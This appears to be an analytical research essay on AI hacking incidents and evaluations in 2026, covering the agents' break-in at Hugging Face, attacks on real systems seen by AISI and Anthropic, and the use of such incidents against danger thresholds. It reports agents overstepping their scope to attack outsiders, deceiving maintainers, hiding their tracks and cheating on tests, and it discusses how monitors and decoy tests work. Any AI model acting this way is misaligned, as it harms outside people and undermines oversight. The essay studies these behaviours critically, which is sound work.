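Computing budget is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents a range of budgets, some far larger than its products offer, and found that agents with more budget were more likely to end up on the message board. A small budget can hide ability. AISI limits its shorter tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. On "The Last Ones", models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A very large budget may instead reveal an ability that almost nobody could pay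 for. Readers can judge this for Zero Energy, because Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The cost of the July attack is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a criminal gang could afford to repeat it.

Unsolvable tasks probably had the largest effect on how the agents behaved. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700).

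The meaning of the 47 depends on what OpenAI counted. Its wording, "93% of the tasks discussed", suggests that it counted each distinct task once, however many messages mentioned it. If so, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks, because only 198 tasks were unsolved and 198 is 93% of 213. No more than 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved could then have been discussed. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of distinct tasks. If it counted messages or agents instead, the 47 would measure how much attention tasks received, and a few tasks that frustrated many agents could account for most of that attention. Either way, the agents on the board overwhelmingly discussed tasks that no model had solved.

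Whether a task was ever solved also doesn't show whether it was possible as assigned. The benchmark's designers think 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken with the assigned flaw, well above the 22% that were never solved. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's version accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so models could pass some of these tasks by using a different flaw.

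An overall attack rate therefore mixes two different groups. Suppose that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, and that 93% of the attackers had never-solved tasks, the same share as among the tasks discussed. Then about 15% of the agents with a never-solved task attacked Hugging Face, compared with about 0.3% of the others. The real numbers will differ, but the same models might have made far fewer attacks in July on a benchmark without broken tasks. The behaviour isn't specific to this benchmark, though, because people often give agents impossible tasks by accident. OpenAI had done so in May with a spreadsheet whose linked files the agent couldn't open.

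### What happened with production prompts

OpenAI later tested how often a model compromises systems outside its task, comparing the bare instructions it uses for research models with those of its commercial products. The rate fell a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and software. With those of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it could fall to less than 1% of the original, though OpenAI calls this result preliminary.

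This dependence on the setting fits with what METR (2026), which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, believes: that a task's prompts and exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. As an easy precaution, developers could run their riskiest tests with instructions closer to those in the products they sell.

The result is less informative about how safe the products are. OpenAI gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. A hundredfold drop from 50% leaves one compromise in 200 runs, while the same drop from 3.5% leaves about one in 2,900. To show that a rate is as low as one in 2,900, OpenAI would need about 8,600 runs with no compromises. "Can drop" also describes the best case rather than the average. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had stopped running the July prototype by July 25, so the figures may well describe a different model.

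A hundredfold reduction would still leave 7 of the 700 agents, and even that few could matter, since in July a single agent started the main message board and a single agent found the credentials. But seven scattered agents might never have found one another, and then the better instructions would have prevented more than the hundredfold figure implies. Only a test that let large numbers of agents interact could settle this.

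The result also doesn't show that the model lost any capability. The instructions changed what the model tended to do, and a model that breaks into systems a hundred times less often can still break into them. Someone who stole the model, or who had approved access for security research, could write different instructions.

### What planned tests miss

One strong reason to trust incidents more than tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, and the test then measures how it behaves when it expects to be graded. For example, in METR's June evaluation, Sol's behaviour during the test made its ability very hard to measure. METR was estimating Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, when METR counted cheating as failure. When it counted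 cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably.

The July attack only partly escapes this objection. The agents knew that they were taking a test and had strong, mistaken views about how its scorer worked, so the attack does not show how agents behave when they think nobody is grading them. But the defences they met at Hugging Face were real. "The Last Ones" had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team. Hugging Face had staff who eventually noticed the agents and threw them out, though by then the agents had spent about two and a half days in its systems. OpenAI argued in its first post that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". That is a reasonable conclusion about a group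 of agents with a large budget, and no AISI test on a simulated network could have supported it at the time.

The incident is still evidence about only one company on one occasion. The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production servers on a Saturday and lost access the following Monday, and the incident doesn't show how they would have done on a weekday. Simulated networks also aren't always easier to break into than real ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Centre also cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

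Testers can narrow the gap by using real targets. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular describes its tests on real commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. But realism also adds risk. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and some agents used it against real people and systems. AISI has since tightened that access, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Testers will probably keep giving up some realism for safety, so incidents will remain one of the few sources of evidence about live defences.

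Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI regards its test results as a minimum, because the model might do more with a bigger budget or better supporting software. Like an incident, a planned test can establish a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum.

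### The attempts nobody counts

Successful break-ins are more likely to become public than failed ones, because a victim has reason to investigate and may have to tell customers, while a failed attempt often leaves only a few error messages. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts to break into outside systems and 10 succeed. If only the successes come to light, the public record will show ten attacks and ten successes, although the true success rate was 1%. Those ten would still prove that such attacks are possible, but they would make the agents look far more reliable than they are.

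OpenAI's technical report mentions several individual failures but gives no total. Its only general statement about failures is that the agents also attempted "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities". Victims can sometimes supply some of the missing information. Dubach notes that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, although the agents still opened one secret containing 136 keys. But those 84 failures were part of a successful attack, and companies that agents probed and failed to enter may not know about the attempt.

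Selection can also hide successes. In early July the agents' traffic brought down a server, and they performed thousands of actions in Hugging Face's systems. A smaller group that took one file and left might have gone unnoticed. When a much larger incident led OpenAI to review its records, the company found that agents in other evaluations had used exposed credentials to enter a few more accounts on outside services. These successes had raised no public alarm.

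The remedy is to search every run, even those where nothing seemed to go wrong. OpenAI did some of this when it reviewed millions of past training and test runs and found the failed attempt of May 8, but it published trends and examples instead of counts. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is more useful because it includes the total. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate is roughly 4% to 15%. The figure applies only to that permissive test and counts only the actions that AISI's reviewers found.

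## How an incident bears on a developer's danger thresholds

A developer has to decide how dangerous a model is even when the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in December 2023 that sets capability thresholds for several kinds of risk. The top level for cybersecurity is Critical. Until August 2026, OpenAI had rated its released models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below.

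OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The zero-day condition is that the model can, "without human intervention", find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The strategy condition is that, when told only the broad aim, it can plan and carry out a complete and "novel" attack on "hardened targets".

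### How well the July attack fits the wording

The July agents clearly developed working zero-day exploits. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several previously unknown flaws in the package server, and OpenAI labels two of the flaws the agents used at Hugging Face as zero-days. Some of the flaws were severe because they let agents run their own commands or become administrators. An attacker who can exploit severe flaws can presumably exploit minor ones, so the threshold's requirement of "all severity levels" is probably not an obstacle.

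"Without human intervention" also fits the incident, since nobody guided the agents. People supplied the task, tools and computing budget, but any test of the threshold would require that. OpenAI also stressed in July that models could find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

The incident fits the threshold's word "many" least well. OpenAI describes zero-days in two places, the package server and Hugging Face's own systems, and two is not many on any ordinary reading. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, but it had no login, so this is little evidence that they could breach protected targets. However, the agents were looking for help with a test and had no reason to attack as many systems as they could.

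It is harder to judge whether the targets were "hardened". OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". But the agents reached Hugging Face partly through credentials that other people had left in public, and OpenAI had given its agents a shared password to the package server. OpenAI later applied a stricter standard to Astra, its next major model. Astra first succeeded in attacking a version of a web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, so OpenAI had it try again on the public version. By that standard, it is uncertain whether Hugging Face's servers were hardened. It is also debatable whether a site that hosts AI models is a "critical system".

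The strategy condition is a closer match because it doesn't require "many" systems. The agents' attack began in a sealed test environment and ended with administrator-level access at another company. Nobody told them to break into Hugging Face, so they had to choose the target as well as the method, which takes at least as much planning as the condition requires. Whether the strategy was "novel" depends on how specifically we describe it. The agents combined public web tools in ways OpenAI called creative and unexpected, but OpenAI also thinks such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". If we accept OpenAI's description of the targets as hardened, the July attack probably met this condition.

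The thresholds apply to a model, whereas hundreds of agents on two models carried out the July attack. The use of a group doesn't in itself rule out the attack as evidence, because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents, or helper agents, when it tested Astra against the same threshold. But the July group was much larger, so its success is weaker evidence about what one customer could do with one copy of the model.

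### The missing classification

Within a week of OpenAI's first post, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that unnamed AI safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached Critical. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quoted the zero-day condition and wrote that the attack seemed to fit it. He also quoted OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether the attack qualified.

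On July 28, OpenAI promised that after its investigation it would review the matter under the framework with two of its safety committees. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome or any classification of the research prototype that drove the attack. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level". This implies that OpenAI had not designated the prototype Critical, though the reason is unclear. OpenAI may have tested the prototype and found it less capable, or it may never have finished an assessment because it had already shut the model down.

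The shutdown went at least as far as the framework's commitment to halt development. According to OpenAI, by July 23 it had reported all work on the prototype's model family shut down, though it found and stopped one more version on July 29. On July 25 it also stopped training and running models derived from the prototype. It moved the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to restricted storage. A formal Critical rating might have changed little about how OpenAI handled the prototype. But governments and other developers would have learned from the rating that a model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol could reach that level, and that other developers' models might too.

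Because OpenAI locked the prototype away, outsiders have to judge its abilities mainly from the attack. Anyone with access to GPT-5.6 Sol can test it again, and several organisations have published results for it. For the prototype, outsiders have OpenAI's account and METR's inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to look only at July 7 to 13. Locking the prototype away was sensible, since copies of it had just attacked two companies, including OpenAI. But OpenAI could let a government tester run it in a fully isolated environment, or publish any results it already has from planned tests.

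### How Astra reached Critical

OpenAI assessed Astra while still investigating the attack. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI noted that Astra had taken no part in exploiting Hugging Face.

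"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard than proof, which makes sense when a mistake could be dangerous. By that standard, the July attack should have been enough to treat the prototype as possibly Critical. Its agents had used zero-days to break into a real company, and the remaining doubts are about how to interpret "many" and "hardened". OpenAI may well have reasoned this way privately, but in its published statements it applies the standard only to Astra.

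On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the attack and the test results as two separate developments that had made the company's work on safeguards more urgent. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its September post, however, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure.

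Both developments seem to have mattered, the attack by tightening the rules for a broad class of models and the threshold by adding stricter ones for Astra. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. By mid-August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The possible Critical rating then extended this monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

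OpenAI also plans to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The new version could usefully include a rule for incidents. For example, if a model's unplanned behaviour plausibly meets part of a threshold, OpenAI could treat the model as possibly Critical until tests show otherwise, and publish the test results by a fixed date.

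### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1 and began releasing it two days later, limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It published the evidence for the designation in its September 1 post and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

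OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test, which measures how well a model exploits known flaws, from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is good evidence of capability, because Astra couldn't have memorised flaws that were not yet public. OpenAI also had a duty to tell V8's maintainers, since anyone else who found the two flaws could use them against the public. Until a fix is available, OpenAI can't safely publish the details that would let outsiders check the finding.

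OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas. Astra developed a working attack on a less protected version of a browser in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. This is the most direct evidence on the zero-day condition, but it again covers only two targets, so the evidence that Astra can attack "many" has to come from the wider tests.

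| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit software like the kind around OpenAI's agents, nearly all of it through zero-days | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (run by OpenAI) | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
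| FrontierCyber, Elite tasks only (Irregular) | The same, at the highest difficulty | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, a much wider range than in the July attack. However, OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI's experts and Irregular therefore differ on whether Astra can defeat hardened targets. They may define "hardened" differently, or Astra may have had more time and more helper agents in OpenAI's laboratory.

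OpenAI announced the designation in looser language than the threshold uses. It wrote that Astra could exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems" without "a person guiding each step", and its research vice-president repeated this to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. "Well-protected" is arguably weaker than "hardened", and a person can intervene without guiding each step. OpenAI seems to have treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution. The same approach would have made it hard to conclude that the July prototype was below the threshold, as the main gap in the evidence was the number of systems.

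### Turning the attack into a test

A developer can recreate the situation that led to an incident and measure how often a model behaves the same way. After the July attack, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, like those the agents had been stuck on, and planted a second copy of the answer in a decoy service outside the assigned target. One decoy imitated an internal package server with a security flaw. Reaching the planted answer took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so a model could not take it by accident. A model passed if it left the decoy alone, however often it failed at its assigned task.

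GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of tests, according to OpenAI's September post (the system card gives 55.4%). Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly 1.3% of the time. The filters were not blocking either model, so the results reflect the models' own behaviour.

The test is good for comparing models because both had the same opportunity to misbehave, and OpenAI can repeat it for every new model without harming outsiders. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the test, although it does penalise cheating in training generally. If so, Astra's restraint carried over to a situation it had not been trained on, which is more reassuring than if it had only learned to pass this particular test.

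OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were nearly or completely impossible, so the 56% does not measure how often Sol attacks other systems in normal use. Astra might still attack on such tasks, even though it never did in these runs. A success rate of 1.3% requires at least 75 runs. If OpenAI ran only 75, and they were independent, Astra's true attack rate could still be as high as about 4%. With 1,000 runs, the limit would be about 0.3%, but up to 60 agents could still attack if OpenAI gave such tasks to 20,000 of them, as it may have done in July.

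A model may also leave a decoy alone because it suspects a trap. OpenAI looked for this in the models' written reasoning and found a lot of speculation about the test. Astra mostly wondered whether its task had been made impossible on purpose, while Sol also considered how the decoy had been set up. This suggests that suspicion of a trap doesn't explain Astra's result, but Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than Sol's. When OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular style, Astra complied in 60.9% of moderately long passages and Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to write down incriminating information.

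The decoy test tempts each agent but leaves out the hundreds of other agents whose presence made a large difference in July. OpenAI built a separate test for their effect, in which an agent finds a message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to bring out the bad behaviour. If it used Sol to make those revisions, the comparison would favour Astra, because the test would be tuned to Sol's weaknesses and might miss Astra's.

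Another reason not to read too much into the zero is that the decoy test measures one kind of overreach, and a model can stop that kind while continuing others. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and found 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, and the break-in at Hugging Face began with credentials that an agent had found. Astra also attacked systems outside its assigned task in AISI's simulations.

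### How developers count their own incidents

In the system card, OpenAI uses the July attack as evidence of propensity. The attack is the reason for the decoy and message-board tests in the alignment chapter, and for the stricter controls on Astra inside the company. In the chapter on hacking ability, OpenAI relies on planned tests and does not cite the attack. That is reasonable for Astra, which took no part in the attack. But in August OpenAI told the public that the attack was a "warning shot", and that without adequate safeguards its models could exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. That is a claim about capability, and OpenAI has apparently not followed it with a formal assessment of the model most responsible for the attack.

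After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during testing, Axios reported. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project measure propensity, as OpenAI's decoys do, but the replays keep the history of the real run, while the decoys recreate only the kind of temptation. Neither method measures how well a model would carry out an attack on a real target. Mythos 5's original attack failed, so a high rate in the replays shows that it was willing to try again, not that it would have succeeded.

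## When the same behaviour is a test result and when it is an incident

On July 21, 2026, AISI published figures on how often AI models cheat in its hacking tests. It defined cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model took to achieve the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model tried this at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Four days later, agents in another AISI test began taking out-of-scope actions against real people. These actions would also have met the definition of cheating, but they reached people outside the test, and AISI declared a security incident when it found out.

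The label affects what a tester does next. A tester can put a cheating rate in a table and continue testing, but after an incident they have to stop the runs, find the people the agents affected and explain what went wrong. AISI later conceded that it had not reconsidered its agents' open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Learning that every model sometimes broke the rules was arguably a reason to reconsider it, although AISI discovered the incident only a week after the cheating figures.

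### Supply-chain attacks on real and invented victims

Agents attempted supply-chain attacks in several tests in 2026, and the attacks differed mainly in who they could hurt. On July 9, agents in OpenAI's research environment began substituting their own version of a software component that other workloads trusted. No other workload is known to have run the substitute.

In a test at Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic reports that 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security vendor's database. The same model carried out the attack on an open-source project in AISI's July test, where it pressured a real maintainer. In September, AISI reported that Astra had done much the same in a simulation where the projects, websites and maintainers were all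 imitations.

| Attack | Who found it | Who announced it, and when | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's PyPI package | Anthropic, by searching test transcripts | Anthropic, on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure | 15 systems installed the package |
| Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project | AISI's security team, three days after the activity began | AISI, on August 4, a week after finding it | The agent deceived and pressured real people, but AISI found no resulting harm |
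| Astra's simulated attacks | AISI, which was looking for them | OpenAI's system card of September 3, then AISI on September 28 | None |

Only the attacks on real targets can show how strangers respond to malicious code. But the 15 installations are hard to interpret, because security companies routinely install new packages to inspect them, and some of the 15 systems may have been checking for malware. In the attack on the open-source project, Mythos 5 tried to persuade a person to accept malicious code and failed. In AISI's simulation, another language model played the maintainers, so Astra's successes are weak evidence that it could deceive a human.

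### How AISI reported its own failure

AISI was using seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. On the morning of July 28, its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The activity had gone unnoticed since July 25 because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

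The agent invented contributors to support its code and, after a public challenge, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. One recipient suspected a trap and opened the file only in an isolated environment. AISI concluded that in several cases the agent failed only narrowly, because alert people stopped it rather than a technical barrier.

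AISI published the number of runs for the two models involved as well as the overall total. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

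The breakdown helps answer an objection from Willison, who was surprised that AISI had given the agents an open connection and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents without cyber classifiers then attacked real targets. If those conditions fully explained the attacks, we would expect attacks in more than one of the 79 runs by other models. Some of those models may have been too weak to try, but Sol was not, since other copies of it had helped attack Hugging Face two weeks earlier.

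Still, 21% is an imperfect estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says that Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Sol might have taken one fewer unsanctioned action, or none, if AISI had run it alone. AISI also cautions that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The count of ten runs is therefore more informative than the count of 19 actions.

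AISI also made mistakes in setting the task. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. The error doesn't explain every case, because agents also went beyond that scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't say in its public summary how many of the ten runs contained the error, so the rate may combine runs with and without it.

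On August 4, the same day as AISI's disclosure, a second testing organisation reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had tried to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### The same temptation in a simulation

AISI then built a test around the behaviour it had seen. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented scenarios in which a model works on a difficult hacking exercise. Earlier attempts have failed, and somebody seems to have left internet access on by accident. Most scenarios open with a summary of the failed work, like those that long-running agents write for themselves when their records grow too long. This lets the researchers start near the point where the model might misbehave,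 without first running it for days.

No command in the test reached a real network. Another language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, generated a simulated response to each command and could go back and correct a response if the tested model detected a mistake. The researchers switched off the cyber classifiers, used the highest reasoning setting and limited each run to 200 turns.

Astra reached the last stage of an attack, delivering malicious code to an outside project, in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer scenarios. AISI ran each scenario five times, for 500 runs, so Astra's 29.2% is exactly 146 runs. No whole number of runs out of 500 gives 6.3%, so Sol's total number of runs was probably slightly different.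 The five runs of each scenario are not fully independent.

Souly and colleagues count a run as reaching the last stage even if the imitation maintainer blocked the code. Under the same rule, Mythos 5's live attack in July would probably have counted as complete, although the incident report describes it as an unsuccessful attempt. The test result depends on what the model did, while the incident report also covers what happened to the victim.

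The 29.2% figure doesn't predict how often Astra would attack during ordinary hacking tests, because the researchers had a model write the scenarios and told it which situations were likely to produce this behaviour. On the other hand, many runs ended while Astra was still struggling to set up a fake identity, so a longer limit might have produced more attacks.

Because of that obstacle, the final rate also depends on skill, not only willingness. Sol may have scored lower partly because it was less able to get through the earlier stages. This could help explain why AISI and OpenAI rank the two models differently. In the decoy tests, Sol did much worse than Astra, which OpenAI describes as better at staying within its authorised scope. A decoy offers a fairly short route to the answer, while AISI's scenarios require a long campaign that a less able model may not finish. A developer that ran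 only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced how often Astra took action against outside targets. In the ten scenarios that had most often led it to do so in early testing, it acted against them in 26 of 50 runs when the instructions listed the permitted networks without explicitly ruling out everything else. After AISI added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49 runs. Testers can easily add such a line, but 4 in 49 is still far too many if the targets are real.

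In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, the same automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A person reading the requests could have refused them, which might have prevented some of these attacks. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a supervisor would have had to notice their attacks some other way.

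### Anthropic's search through old tests

After OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought an agent could have reached the internet. On July 30 it announced that it had found three incidents, each involving a different organisation. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on.

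One of the three was the PyPI attack. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 misidentified a real company as the fictional target, which had a similar name. Over four runs, it attacked the company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the third, an internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations and stopped when it identified the organisations as real.

The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found nothing else as severe.

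As in the Hugging Face case, the rate depends heavily on which runs we count. The first three incidents took place in six runs, or about one in every 23,500 of the transcripts that Anthropic first searched. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs. The lower rate includes many agents that probably had no working connection or could solve their task normally, whereas every agent in the recreation had the opportunity and a reason to act harmfully. A developer deciding how urgently to fix a broken test should use the 80% figure. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took such an action in about 30% of runs, so replacing the model would not have been enough.

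### Who needs to know

Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, the website that hosts the project. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and the two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents. The people notified had practical reasons to want the information, since a maintainer might still trust a contributor who didn't exist, and a company might still be using a password that an agent had copied.

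Astra's attacks were simulated, so nobody needed a warning, and OpenAI and AISI could choose where and when to describe them. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI put the findings in Astra's system card but left them out of the launch announcement. Socket sells software that protects against such attacks, so it has a reason to publicise them, but its complaint about the omission is fair because a customer who read only the announcement would have seen OpenAI's favourable tests without AISI's unfavourable one.

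Planned tests can also create a duty to notify someone, as Astra's discovery of two unreported browser flaws did. The decision to tell outsiders should therefore depend on whether the test produced anything that could affect them, such as a working attack on software they use, rather than on whether the behaviour is called a test result.

A tester's mistake also becomes an incident only if it can affect someone outside the test. Mathur reports that the internet was off in every run of Zero Energy, so AISI's setup error there only made the result harder to interpret. Anthropic's configuration mistakes, by contrast, exposed strangers to attack.

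Other people use the word "incident" more broadly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor whose entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) lists Astra's release under the heading "incident or hazard". A product launch can reasonably count as a hazard if the product is good at hacking, but a count of the entries in such a monitor will combine warnings about future harm with break-ins that have already happened.

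An agent can also turn a test into an incident by publishing something itself. In an episode reported in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview left a sandbox and, without being asked, posted details of the exploit it had used. Leaving a sandbox can be an ordinary test result if the tester wants to know whether the model can do it. But posting the method bypasses coordinated disclosure, so people lose the chance to decide what to publish and when.

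A short test before release would not necessarily have caught such behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. If dangerous behaviour takes days of networked work to appear, developers will keep learning about some of it from incidents, even if they test carefully.

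### Whether the models knew the targets were real

If an agent attacks a real person it believes is part of an exercise, it has made a mistake about its surroundings. If it knows the person is real, it has shown that it is willing to hurt someone to finish a task. The victim suffers the same harm either way, but the remedies differ, because better information might have prevented the attack in the first case and would not have in the second.

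On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later withdrew the claim about belief, saying that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

The three models differed. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it had found a complete copy of it, and stopped when it saw its mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, since it usually kept attacking when Anthropic replayed the run.

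The most worrying case is Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated during the PyPI attack, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to identify the system as real. This suggests that the goal of finishing the task distorted how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the system was real, the model described a greater risk of harm but continued the attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

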